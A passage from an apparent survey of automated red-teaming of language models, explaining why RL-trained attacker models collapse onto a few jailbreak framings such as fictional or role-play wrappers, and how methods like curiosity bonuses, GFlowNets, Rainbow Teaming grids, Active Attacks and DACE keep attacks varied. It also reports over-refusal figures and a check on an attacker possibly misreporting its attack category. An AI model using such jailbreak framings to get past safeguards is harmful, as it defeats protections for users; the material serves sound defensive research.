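| 16 | 0 | none in the group |

When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the numerator and $\sigma_r$ are both zero, and a tiny constant that developers add to the denominator makes the advantage zero rather than undefined. These cases can be common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of groups gave no learning signal when a model trained on school mathematics problems with four answers per group.

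The formula does not depend on what the attacks say. Four successes get +1.73 each whether they use four different tricks or the same one. If three of them use one trick and the fourth uses another, the first trick receives a total weight of 5.2 and the second receives 1.7. A lone success on a difficult goal gets a large value even if it used the attacker's usual trick. If the usual trick works every time, the attacker gets no signal, so training does not push it to try another.

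Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that this indifference is enough to cause collapse even when no answer is better than another. They study mathematics problems with several correct solutions. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model writes solution $y$, $\eta$ the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step), and $A^+$ the advantage that all correct solutions share. For two correct solutions $y_1$ and $y_2$, the expected change in one training step is

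$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\, A^{+}\, G\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big)$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $y_1$ is already more common, so its lead tends to grow, and a larger lead grows faster. In the selection example, two kinds with equal success rates kept their shares, but here the more common one increases its lead because it appears more often in the group and so receives more of the update.

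Once a solution becomes rare enough, it stops being sampled. With groups of 16 samples, a solution with a 1% probability appears in only about 15% of groups, and it can't receive an advantage in the rest. Lochab and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a toy model that chose from a fixed list of outputs, three of which were correct. Even when the model started with equal probabilities, GRPO settled on whichever correct output had become more likely by chance. Training an attacker on many goals gives some protection, since a trick missing from one group may appear in another.

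GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, similar to the one Perez and colleagues used. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that this penalty limits how far the model drifts but doesn't stop it from settling on one kind of high-reward output. Perez and colleagues' results suggest that a heavy enough penalty does help keep attacks varied, though the attacks succeed somewhat less often. Both sets of GRPO experiments described next include such a penalty, and the attacks became narrow in both.

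### AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, applied GRPO to both sides of the loop. In their method, AdvGRPO, developed at Microsoft, the attacker first trains alone against a fixed defender. The two then train in turn, switching every 10 steps. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, acts as judge and rates each of the defender's answers from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the attacker's goal ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The attacker's main reward is

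$$R = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

which lies between 0 and 1, and is zero for an answer that has nothing to do with the goal. The attacker earns a second reward if its own message keeps to the goal, follows the strategy in its instructions and reads well. Bullwinkel and colleagues turn each reward into an advantage separately before adding them, so that a reward that varies little within a group still counts. Half of the defender's training requests are attacks, for which it earns $1-R$. The other half are harmless, and it earns a score for answering them helpfully.

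The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B as the defender. The first three columns are attack success rates in percent, and the last is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in the XSTest benchmark that the model answered.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 82.8 |
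| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 93.6 |

AdvGRPO made the defender much safer with little over-refusal on this test. Over-refusal was higher on WildJailbreak's harmless requests, where the defender trained against the larger attacker answered 88.8%, down from 99.2%. The figures for the two rival methods come from Paulus's paper, where the untrained model scored 31.6 on HarmBench instead of 18.8, so small differences between methods mean little.

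The defender seems to learn more from a strong attacker. When Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped the attacker's solo training, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, averaged over three runs, rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, though the runs varied widely. They explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones, so the defender wins too early and learns little.

The same attackers became repetitive. After training, they almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel, whatever the goal, and varied only the phrasing. Token entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's next word is, also fell during training. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a bonus to keep entropy high, which raised its final value from 1.02 to 1.60. The attacker then used documentaries, training courses and consultancy reports instead of novels, but it still presented the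 request in a harmless fictional or professional setting, and its success rate fell from 84% to 73%. Unpredictable wording is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has more than one strategy.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the attackers in this comparison against a fixed GPT-4.1, so the comparison doesn't show how co-training affects variety. It also doesn't include a score for the untrained attacker, so we can't tell how much variety was lost. Some of the sameness may come from the second reward, which the attacker received for following its assigned strategy. The researchers suggest that narrow attacks may explain why the defender still failed on about a quarter of DAN's jailbreaks, but they did not test this by training another defender on more varied attacks.

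### How to measure variety

Researchers measure the variety of attacks in three main ways, which can disagree.

Some compare wording. For two attacks, let $U$ and $V$ be the sets of three-word sequences that each contains. Their Jaccard distance is

$$1 - \frac{|U \cap V|}{|U \cup V|}$$

which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they share nothing. This catches copying but misses a trick that the attacker has reworded.

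Other measures compare the meanings of attacks. A model trained for this purpose, called an encoder, turns each attack into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The cosine distance between two embeddings, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, is small for similar texts. It can detect a trick that is repeated in different words, but it is also affected by features such as length.

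The third way is to sort attacks into named kinds and see how evenly they are spread across those kinds. Liu and colleagues did this when they counted the effective number of tactics. The result depends on the list of kinds, and attacks of the same kind can become more alike without changing the count.

Tava uses embeddings for the main measure. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average distance between the attacks written for goal $b$ after $u$ updates of the attacker. The share of the initial spread that remains is

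$$\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A value of 1 means the spread hasn't changed, and 0.75 means it has fallen by a quarter. Tava chose 0.75 as the threshold for a real reduction. The measure compares attacks on the same goal, so an attacker can't score well simply because its goals differ.

Even before training, longer attacks were closer together. The average distance was 0.24–0.26 among the shortest third of attack pairs and about 0.20 among the longest third. An attacker whose only change was to write longer messages would appear to lose roughly a tenth of its spread, possibly more.

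### Three runs with the same result

In the first of two preprints, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava tested whether AdvGRPO's narrowing would appear in a simpler loop. The attacker was Qwen2.5 14B, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, a classifier judged the answers, and GRPO updated the attacker using success as the only reward. The instructions suggested no strategies. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained by DPO to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it had given.

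To track progress, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests after every update. The untrained defender answered them all, so changes in success reflect only changes in the attacker.

After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the spread in the three runs had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of its initial value. The share of requests on which the first attack succeeded had risen from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. Before falling, the spread rose to 141% of its initial value after the first update in one run, and to 166% after the second in another. It first dropped below 75% after 12, 10 and 11 updates, but the decline was uneven, and in one run it was back up to 83% at update 18.

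The attackers' choice of strategy changed more than their tendency to repeat themselves. Across the three runs, attacks framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of the successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, while attacks asking for the content in another form, such as a summary or a translation, shrank from 53% to 16%. Near-duplicates, by Tava's cutoff, also rose from at most 4.5% of attack pairs to between 13% and 21% by the end.

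One run was less concentrated than the others, with four strategies each accounting for between 17% and 32% of successes, but its measured spread had fallen just as far. In a later analysis of the same three runs, Tava found one in which the mix of strategies became more even while attacks using the same strategy for the same request grew more alike, with their average distance falling from 0.208 to 0.130. Selection can therefore favour particular versions of a strategy, which a count of strategies would miss, as well as particular strategies.

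About a quarter of the measured loss could be due to length, since by the end the attacks were 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as at the start. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final values rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, still well below 1. This correction is rough because nearly all the later pairs in two of the runs fell into the longest of three length bands. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing the spread had dropped, which makes the agreement between the runs look somewhat more certain than it is.

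### With a fixed defender or a slower attacker

Those runs could not show what caused the narrowing, because they differed only in their random choices. In the second preprint, Tava compared three versions of the loop. The first repeated the co-training, the second kept the defender fixed throughout, and the third halved the attacker's learning rate.

| | Co-training | Fixed defender | Halved learning rate |
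|---|---|---|---|
| Initial spread kept at iteration 12 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Initial spread kept at iteration 24 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| First iteration below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks that succeed at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeed at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Each version ran only once, and chance had a large effect early on. The co-training and fixed-defender versions were identical until the defender's first update, after the second iteration, yet their spreads already differed by 0.16 at that point. The comparison at iteration 24 is more reliable, because the earlier co-training runs differed little by that stage.

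At iteration 12, the halved learning rate seems to have preserved nearly all of the spread, but its attacker had also learned much less, with 16% of its attacks succeeding. So Tava also compared the versions at similar success rates. At checkpoints where 50–60% of attacks succeeded, the average spread was 0.87 with co-training, 0.71 with the halved rate and 0.64 with the fixed defender. Much of the apparent benefit of slower learning came from the attacker having made less progress, though each average is based on at most four checkpoints.

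### Six possible causes

Tava used these runs and detailed records of the earlier ones to examine six possible causes.

Attacks narrowed sooner against a fixed defender than in co-training, so narrowing doesn't require the defender to change. This is evidence against the idea that attacks narrow mainly because the defender learns to refuse most of them, leaving only a few that still work. However, the co-trained defender was trained very lightly, with at most 96 examples and about 12 steps per update, and 57–65% of attacks still beat the current defender in the last four iterations. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about defenders that learn quickly.

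The choice of training data does not explain the narrowing. Of the 1,536 attacks written in each iteration, about 1,200 to 1,500 had a nonzero advantage, and the attacker trained on a random sample of up to 512 of these. The variety of that sample was within 2% of the variety of all valid attacks for the same requests.

A few oversized updates could also have narrowed the attacker's range. In the fixed-defender run, one early update moved the attacker hundreds of times further from its starting model than most updates did, which may have made the narrowing start sooner. Oversized updates can't be the main cause, because the run with the halved learning rate had none and still lost 30% of its spread.

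The narrowing might be an artifact of the measure. Attacks became 1.4 to 1.9 times as long, and adjusting for length removed about half of the narrowing in the run with the halved learning rate, but only about a tenth with the fixed defender. The word-overlap measure, average Jaccard distance, did not fall. It was 0.95 in the first iteration, close to the maximum of 1, and stayed within 4% of that value in every run. Tava treats this measure as saturated, but it had plenty of room to fall, so it does show that the attackers were not repeating themselves word for word. It can't show whether they were rewording the same trick, as the shared openings and the embeddings suggest. Tava used only one encoder, and nobody read the attacks to check which strategies they used.

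That leaves two causes that work together, as in the selection example. One is that some attacks succeed more often than others to begin with. Over the first 12 iterations, in all three versions, attacks that most resembled a successful attack from the previous iteration succeeded 13–14 percentage points more often than those that most resembled a failed one. Attacks with the most common opening had an advantage of 5–16 points. Tava could not tell where these advantages come from. The defender may have a real weakness, the judge may wrongly favour certain attacks, or the attacker may get better at a trick simply by practising it.

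The other cause is the reward, which gives attacks that succeed more often a larger share of the next batch. In all 72 attacker updates of the first study, the successful attacks were more similar to one another than the attacks as a whole were. During co-training, the average advantage of attacks with the common opening was positive in iterations 9 to 14 and near zero from iteration 17 on, when the average for other attacks was negative. GRPO's formula produces this kind of shift. While successes are rare, it gives more weight to raising the probability of each success than to lowering that of each failure. Once successes are common, it gives more weight to lowering the probability of each failure.

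This account fits the records, but Tava did not test it directly by changing the reward, or measure whether an update made a given successful attack more likely. If the account is right, a strategy that is over-represented among successful attacks should take a larger share of the next iteration's attacks. The rank correlations for this relationship were close to zero in the first study's runs, at 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01 (1 would be a perfect match), and higher in the new runs, at 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30. The seven strategy labels may be too coarse to show selection among versions of the same trick, but the weak correlations still leave part of the account unsupported.

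Both preprints have the same author, use the same two fairly small models and the same judge, and cover only single messages. They show clearly that narrowing can happen in this set-up, but they are weaker evidence about its cause and cannot show how common it is in larger systems.

### Delay and prevention

At iteration 12, co-training had kept 0.39 more of the initial spread than training against a fixed defender. By iteration 24, the gap was 0.03. Tava had planned the main analysis for iteration 12 and extended the runs after seeing the results. In this case, co-training only delayed the loss of variety, but the results at iteration 12 alone would have suggested that it prevented the loss.

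Co-training may also delay the narrowing by less than Tava's estimate of about six iterations. That estimate is based on the spread falling below 0.75 at iteration 16 with co-training and at iteration 10 with a fixed defender. But the three co-training runs in the first study fell below 0.75 at iterations 10 to 12, almost as early as the fixed-defender run. At iteration 12, they had kept 0.70 to 0.76 of their spread, compared with 0.50 against the fixed defender, so co-training probably did slow the narrowing, but by less than the newest run suggests.

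The selection example shows that slower learning can delay narrowing without preventing it. If each round multiplied the odds by only the square root of 1.67, the favoured kind of attack would still reach 95%, but in 20 rounds instead of 10. Tava's run with the halved learning rate stayed around 0.70 for its last four iterations, and it may have levelled off or only paused.

The main evidence that co-training preserves variety comes from Liu and colleagues, whose self-play attacks were more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Their algorithm compares each attack's reward with rewards across the whole batch, whereas GRPO compares it with rewards for attacks on the same goal. But their reward doesn't favor variety either, so the reward can't explain the different result.

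This may be because Liu's defender trained at every step and gave harmless responses to almost all of its own attacker's messages by the end, whereas Tava's kept losing. In the selection example, suppose the defender learned fastest from the attacks it met most often, so that the favoured kind's success rate fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of share it gained. At a share of 50%, it would succeed only 21% of the time, the same as the others, and its share would stop growing. This would prevent the narrowing as long as the defender kept up. In Tava's co-training run, the success rate of the common opening instead rose from 35% in iterations 7 to 12 to 62% in iterations 19 to 24.

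An attacker's messages may also stay varied because it almost never succeeds, so it gets little reward to converge on and hasn't found anything that works. Tava's slow attacker looked varied at iteration 12 for much the same reason. Comparing the two kinds of attacker at equal success rates, over a run long enough for both to settle, would help distinguish real prevention of narrowing from delay and from weak attackers.

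One result already suggests that co-training is not enough by itself. OpenAI trained GPT-Red on a far larger scale, but Wallace and colleagues report that self-play with a single defender often collapsed to a narrow class of attacks. Tava expects that changing the defender or the learning rate would mainly affect when the narrowing happens, and thinks changing the reward is more likely to prevent it.

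## Methods that keep the attacks varied

Rewarding an attacker only for success favours attacks that already work, and slowing its learning mostly delays the loss of variety. Since 2024, researchers have tried to keep attacks varied by changing the reward, the attacker's training target, how they store attacks, and the defender's own training. For each method, it matters whether the attacks became more varied and whether a defender trained on them resisted attacks from other sources.

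### A bonus for being different

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, began with the kind of attacker that Perez and colleagues had trained. A heavier penalty for leaving the starting model limits how far that attacker can narrow, but it also ties the attacker to a model that may be bad at attacking. They added two terms to the objective instead:

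$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

$R(y)$ is the reward for a harmful answer $y$ to the attack $x$, and the second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The third term is an entropy bonus, which is larger when the attacker gave its choice a low probability. Each $B_i$ is a novelty reward, which is higher the less $x$ resembles earlier attacks by some measure of text similarity. The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each bonus.

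The earlier selection example shows how such a bonus works. Suppose there are only two kinds of attack, which succeed 35% and 21% of the time, and each attack also earns $\lambda$ times the share of attacks that are of the other kind. If $p$ is the share of the more successful kind, it stops growing when both kinds earn the same:

$$0.35 + \lambda(1-p) = 0.21 + \lambda p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{0.07}{\lambda}$$

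With $\lambda = 0.28$, the share settles at 75%, and 31.5% of all attacks succeed instead of 35%. With $\lambda$ at 0.14 or below, the bonus is too small and the favoured kind takes over. The right weight therefore depends on an advantage that the developers don't know beforehand. The example also assumes that the bonus depends on the kind of attack. A bonus based on text similarity can reward an attacker for only rewording its usual attack.

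Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make rewording less profitable. At OpenAI, they first used a language model to produce thousands of different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging the defender's answer. They then trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. For each goal it wrote five attacks in a row, with its earlier attempts in view, and each attack earned

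$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diff}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{example}}$ keeps the first attack close to a sample attack for that goal. The samples differ from goal to goal, so this helps keep the attacks apart. $R_{\text{length}}$ penalises long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise seem original by adding padding. $R_{\text{diff}}$ applies from the second attack on:

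$$R_{\text{diff}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

Here $p_T$ is the new attack, $p_t$ is an earlier one for the same goal, and sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Because of the maximum, the new attack must differ from the most similar earlier one, not just from earlier attacks on average. Before comparing two attacks, Beutel and colleagues subtract the part of each embedding that lies in the space spanned by the sample attacks. That part mostly reflects the goal, and what remains, $\phi_{\text{style}}$, should reflect the tactic. Multiplying the rewards instead of adding them also stops the attacker from making up for repetition with a high success rate.

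They attacked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and trained each attacker three times. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Diversity | Diversity of style | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity bonus | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals, one attack each | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
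| Full method | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

By these measures, the curiosity bonus helped somewhat, but its success rate varied greatly between runs, and Beutel and colleagues found that its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader. The full method's attacks were clearly more varied.

However, the success rates come from OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags unsafe text of any kind. When success was judged by each goal's own yes-or-no question, the attackers trained to write several attacks in a row reached their assigned goal only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the single-attack version. They had mostly learned to elicit something the filter would flag. This didn't happen with prompt injections, where the goal's own question was the only test of success. On that task, the full method was barely better than the single-attack version in success (35% against 32%) or style (0.62 against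 0.56), and both gaps are within the variation between runs.

Beutel and colleagues didn't train a defender, so their experiment addresses only variety. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) later tested defenders in *Active Attacks*, including some trained on attacks found with a curiosity bonus. They collected 1,024 attacks with each of several methods, paired each attack with a refusal, and fine-tuned four small models on the pairs. They then tested every defender on attacks from all the methods. Defenders trained on a curiosity-style attacker's output withstood 82.9% of these attacks, compared with 81.5% for those trained on a plain reinforcement learner's output. The gap is smaller than the variation between runs, so the curiosity bonus gave the defender no measurable benefit in this experiment.

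### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which tries to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. An attack with half the reward should still turn up half as often. The training loss for an attack $x$ is

$$L(x) = \big(\log \pi(x) + \log Z - \log R(x)\big)^2, \qquad R(x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{h(x)/\beta}$$

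where $h(x)$ is the probability, according to the judge, that the defender's answer is harmful, and $Z$ is a learned constant. If the loss is zero for every attack, then $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z$, which is exactly the proportional target.

The exponential can make this target much narrower than "proportional" suggests. If two attacks are equally likely under the starting model and have $h = 0.9$ and $h = 0.6$, the attacker should write the better one 1.35 times as often as the other when $\beta = 1$, but 20 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. Yun's formulas also show that reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model has the same ideal solution. The practical difference is that the GFlowNet loss can be computed for any stored attack, so a rare success can keep contributing to training long after the attacker wrote it.

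Lee and colleagues then added a smoothing phase, training the attacker to imitate the successful attacks it had collected. They report that defenders trained on the resulting attacks resisted other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Yun's test partly supports this, since GFlowNet-trained defenders withstood 91.0% of the mixed attacks, about 8 percentage points more than defenders trained with the curiosity bonus.

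The attacks still narrowed. Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet attackers often varied the wording within a few easy categories and rarely reached the harder ones. They give three examples from one attacker, all requests for help finding where somebody lives. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes GFlowNets as notorious for unstable training and mode collapse, which noisy rewards make worse. Its method avoids estimating $Z$, which is the same for every attack and so cancels out when the loss compares two attacks. It also adds a safeguard against attackers that settle on gibberish. The paper reports more varied and more successful attacks.

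### An archive with a place for every kind

A developer can also take the decision about what to keep away from the attacker. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, store attacks in a grid. One side lists risk categories, such as fraud, and the other lists attack styles, such as role play. Each cell holds the best attack found so far for that combination. One step works as follows:

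1. The program picks a stored attack and a target cell at random.
2. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the target cell.
3. The defender answers the new attack.
4. A judge compares the result with that of the attack already in the cell, and the winner stays.

Rainbow Teaming is a form of quality-diversity search, which looks for good solutions of many different kinds. It adapts an older algorithm called MAP-Elites. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) describes MAP-Elites as changing a stored item at random, then working out which cell the result belongs in. Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell first, so it can steer towards gaps. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that moving attacks between cells is worthwhile because an attack that works for criminal planning may work for cybercrime after small changes.

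A made-up example shows how using the grid differs from simply keeping the highest-scoring attacks. Eight attacks arrive one after another, and there is room to store four. The grid has two topics and two styles.

| Attack | Topic | Style | Success rate | Among the best four | In the final grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud | Role play | 60% | Yes | No |
| 2 | Fraud | Role play | 80% | Yes | No |
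| 3 | Privacy | Role play | 50% | No | Yes |
| 4 | Fraud | Role play | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Fraud | Misspelling | 30% | No | Yes |
| 6 | Fraud | Role play | 70% | Yes | No |
| 7 | Privacy | Misspelling | 20% | No | Yes |
| 8 | Privacy | Role play | 40% | No | No |

Keeping the best four gives an average success rate of 75%, but all four are role play about fraud, so later steps build only on that kind. The grid's average is only 47.5%, but it keeps one attack of each kind, and three out of four later steps start from something other than role play about fraud. Attack 7 survives with a 20% success rate because it competes only with other misspelled requests about privacy. The grid prevents one kind from growing at the expense of the rest, as the favoured kind did in the selection example.

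The grid can't separate attacks by features that its designers left out. Attacks 1, 2, 4 and 6 might use four different personas, yet only one of the four attacks stays in the grid.

Samvelyan and colleagues report that training a defender on the archive made it more resistant to unseen attacks and to further rounds of Rainbow Teaming, without making it less helpful. Later work has borrowed from the method more than it has tested it. Beutel and colleagues say that it relies more on people choosing the kinds of variety by hand, and Yun and colleagues say that such methods can still concentrate on easy attacks, but neither group included it in their experiments.

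### Making old attacks stop paying

Yun's own method, Active Attacks, keeps the attacks varied by retraining the defender. The attacker trains with the GFlowNet loss, and successful attacks go into a permanent collection. At regular intervals, the defender generates a refusal to every attack collected so far and trains on the pairs. The attacker is then reset to its original parameters and its recent memory is emptied, much as Gao and colleagues had reset theirs. The easy attacks no longer receive a reward, so the reset attacker has to find different ones. After five rounds, Yun and colleagues train a final attacker to imitate the whole collection.

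This method lets each attacker narrow to a few kinds of attack, blocks the attacks that attacker found, and combines the results. That may be why it worked better than the co-training in Tava's runs, where one attacker continued throughout and the defender trained only lightly.

Attacks can differ in wording but still be of the same kind, so Yun and colleagues gave each attack a category from Llama Guard 2, which also served as judge. They then measured the chance that two randomly chosen attacks belong to different categories. The curiosity and GFlowNet attackers did fairly well on embedding distance but poorly on this measure. Active Attacks did well on both.

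Defenders trained on its attacks withstood 99.7% of the mixed test set, up from 39.6% before training. Yun and colleagues also used attacks found against a 1.5-billion-parameter model to fine-tune nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters, which then withstood 97.5–99.4% of attacks. When fine-tuned on plain GFlowNet data, the same models withstood between 56% and 99.7%. The extra defender training added only 6% to the running time.

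The paper's claimed improvement in cross-attack success, "from 0.07% to 31.28%", compares two different match-ups. GFlowNet attacks succeeded against the defender trained with Active Attacks 0.07% of the time, and Active Attacks succeeded against the GFlowNet-trained defender 31.28% of the time. The advertised gain of more than 400 times is the ratio of these rates, but no single attacker or defender improved by that factor.

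The methods being compared also generate the attacks in these tests, mostly using the same small model as the attacker, so the attacks come from outside sources only in a limited sense. They don't include jailbreaks written by people.

I am more worried about over-refusal. All the safety training pairs end in a refusal, and one of the example attacks is only a question about whether it is wrong to dislike someone of a different race, which an assistant should answer. The trained model did about as well as the original on six general tests, including science questions and school mathematics, but none of those tests would show whether it refuses harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

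### A grid inside the loop

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, bring a grid into co-training. Theirs has 120 cells, formed from 12 risk categories and Rainbow Teaming's 10 attack styles. The attacker must name a cell before it writes, and every successful attack goes into an archive, which can hold many attacks per cell. Let $p_b$ be the share of archived attacks in cell $b$. The evenness of the archive is its entropy, $H = -\sum_b p_b \ln p_b$, which is highest when all cells are equally full. The attacker earns a diversity reward for an attack $x$ that makes the archive more even:

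$$R_{\text{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{H(\text{archive with } x) - H(\text{archive})}{\text{largest gain possible from one attack}}\right)$$

Suppose a four-cell archive holds 6, 2, 1 and 1 attacks. Another attack in the fullest cell would lower the entropy and earn a diversity reward of 0. An attack in the second cell would raise the entropy by 0.032, and one in either of the last two would raise it by 0.080. Dividing these increases by the largest, 0.080, gives rewards of 0.40 and 1. Without the division, the rewards would shrink as the archive grew, because one attack among thousands hardly changes each cell's share of the total. A failed attack earns half the diversity reward, which gives the attacker some reason to explore cells where it can't yet succeed.

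The attacker earns nothing extra by rewording attacks within a full cell, but it could instead misreport which cell it is using. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had an independent classifier label 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. The classifier's labels matched the declared cells 94–96% of the time, with no downward trend.

The attacker and defender take turns training with GRPO, and each defender step combines 64 new attacks with 32 from the archive. The program counts how often each archived attack has recently beaten the defender and how often it has failed. To guard against forgetting, it favours attacks that still work and those it has seldom retested.

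With the diversity reward, successful attacks filled all 120 cells of the archive by the end of training, compared with about 35% without it. The comparison with MAGIC, an earlier co-training method without a grid, is less clear-cut. In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacks reached 88% of the cells and MAGIC's reached 46%, but their entropies were nearly the same (3.46 and 3.38), equivalent to spreading attacks evenly over about 32 cells for DACE and 29 for MAGIC. Most of DACE's attacks were still concentrated in a minority of the cells they reached.

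The next table shows attack success rates in percent for Qwen2.5 7B as the defender. WildJailbreak is a fixed set of 2,000 disguised requests. Three judges score the results on it, and one of them, Qwen3Guard, also supplied the training reward. The last three columns show results for attack methods that search for weaknesses in the finished defender. AutoDAN-Turbo builds up a library of strategies, and X-Teaming attacks over several turns.

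| Defender | WildJailbreak, Qwen3Guard | WildJailbreak, WildGuard | WildJailbreak, GPT-4o | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1 | 86.3 | 65.6 | 44.4 | 75.0 | 94.9 |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2 | 56.8 | 40.1 | 31.9 | 66.9 | 89.9 |
| MAGIC | 19.8 | 46.7 | 26.2 | 25.3 | 54.7 | 85.4 |
| DACE | 6.8 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 17.8 | 42.8 | 79.1 |

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that DACE's 6.8% holds only for the judge it trained with. With GPT-4o as judge, its lead over MAGIC on this benchmark shrinks to half a point. The results against attackers that use search are better evidence. DACE leads by 7.5 points against PAIR and 12 against AutoDAN-Turbo, but by only 1–2 points against three other search methods. These results come from single runs, and the figures for the other methods are taken from MAGIC's paper. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average lead was larger, at 11 points.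 The Qwen defender answered 94% of the harmless requests in XSTest both before and after training, so these gains came with little over-refusal.

It's harder to tell how much of the defender's improvement came from variety. Removing the diversity reward raised the WildJailbreak figure from 6.8% to 15.0%, while giving MAGIC's attacker the grid without the reward changed its result by only half a point. That suggests the improvement came from the reward rather than the grid. But these are also single runs, scored by the training judge, whose scores had exaggerated DACE's lead elsewhere. Yu and colleagues also report no results for the reduced versions against searching attackers.

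Removing the attacker's preparatory training hurt results more, raising the figure to 30.1%. During this training, the attacker learns to imitate about 40,000 rewrites by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, spread roughly evenly over the ten styles. Some of DACE's strength may therefore come from a larger model's examples. Yu and colleagues did not compare DACE with Active Attacks or any of the four older methods.

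### The cost in attack success

Against a defender that never changes, variety usually costs some success, because repeating the best trick is hard to beat. Beutel's attacker gave up 17 percentage points compared with plain reinforcement learning, and AdvGRPO's entropy bonus cost 11. Active Attacks showed no such cost in a comparison that used another safety classifier as judge. Success rose from 82% with a plain GFlowNet to 87%, and embedding distance rose from 0.47 to 0.53. (The paper prints exactly the same success rate for a run with a different judge, so one of the entries may be a mistake.)

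When the defender learns, a narrow attacker can become weaker as well as more repetitive. Yu and colleagues tested the attackers trained with MAGIC and DACE on four models that neither had trained against, using 600 harmful requests. An untrained attacker succeeded 33% of the time on average. MAGIC's attacker succeeded 44% of the time midway through training but 14% at the end, while DACE's rose from 63% to 68%. The comparison uses one run of each method, so the diversity reward may not be the only reason for the difference.

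DACE's attacker also did better against much stronger models. Yu and colleagues used it in AutoDAN-Turbo in place of the usual attacking model and ran 320 harmful requests. It succeeded on 15% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 21% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with 12% and 13% for MAGIC's attacker and 7% and 10% for an untrained one. With a single attempt and no search, DACE's attacker succeeded on less than 4% of requests against either model, and its advantage over the untrained attacker was only about 2 percentage points. Yu and colleagues take the larger advantage with search as a sign that the attacker had learned a broad range of starting points for a search. They argue that if it had only memorised one effective trick, the search should have found something as good by itself, and the advantage would have disappeared.

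## Why a defender can fail against attackers it did not train with

Developers usually judge a defender by how often it fails against the attacker it trains with. This failure rate is an average over the attacks that attacker writes, so it can be low even if a kind of attack it rarely writes still works most of the time.

### Three failure rates for one defender

Suppose the attacker writes three kinds of attack in very unequal amounts.

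| Kind of attack | Share of the attacker's output | Defender fails on | Adds to the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 2% | 1.8 points |
| Second | 9% | 20% | 1.8 points |
| Third | 1% | 60% | 0.6 points |

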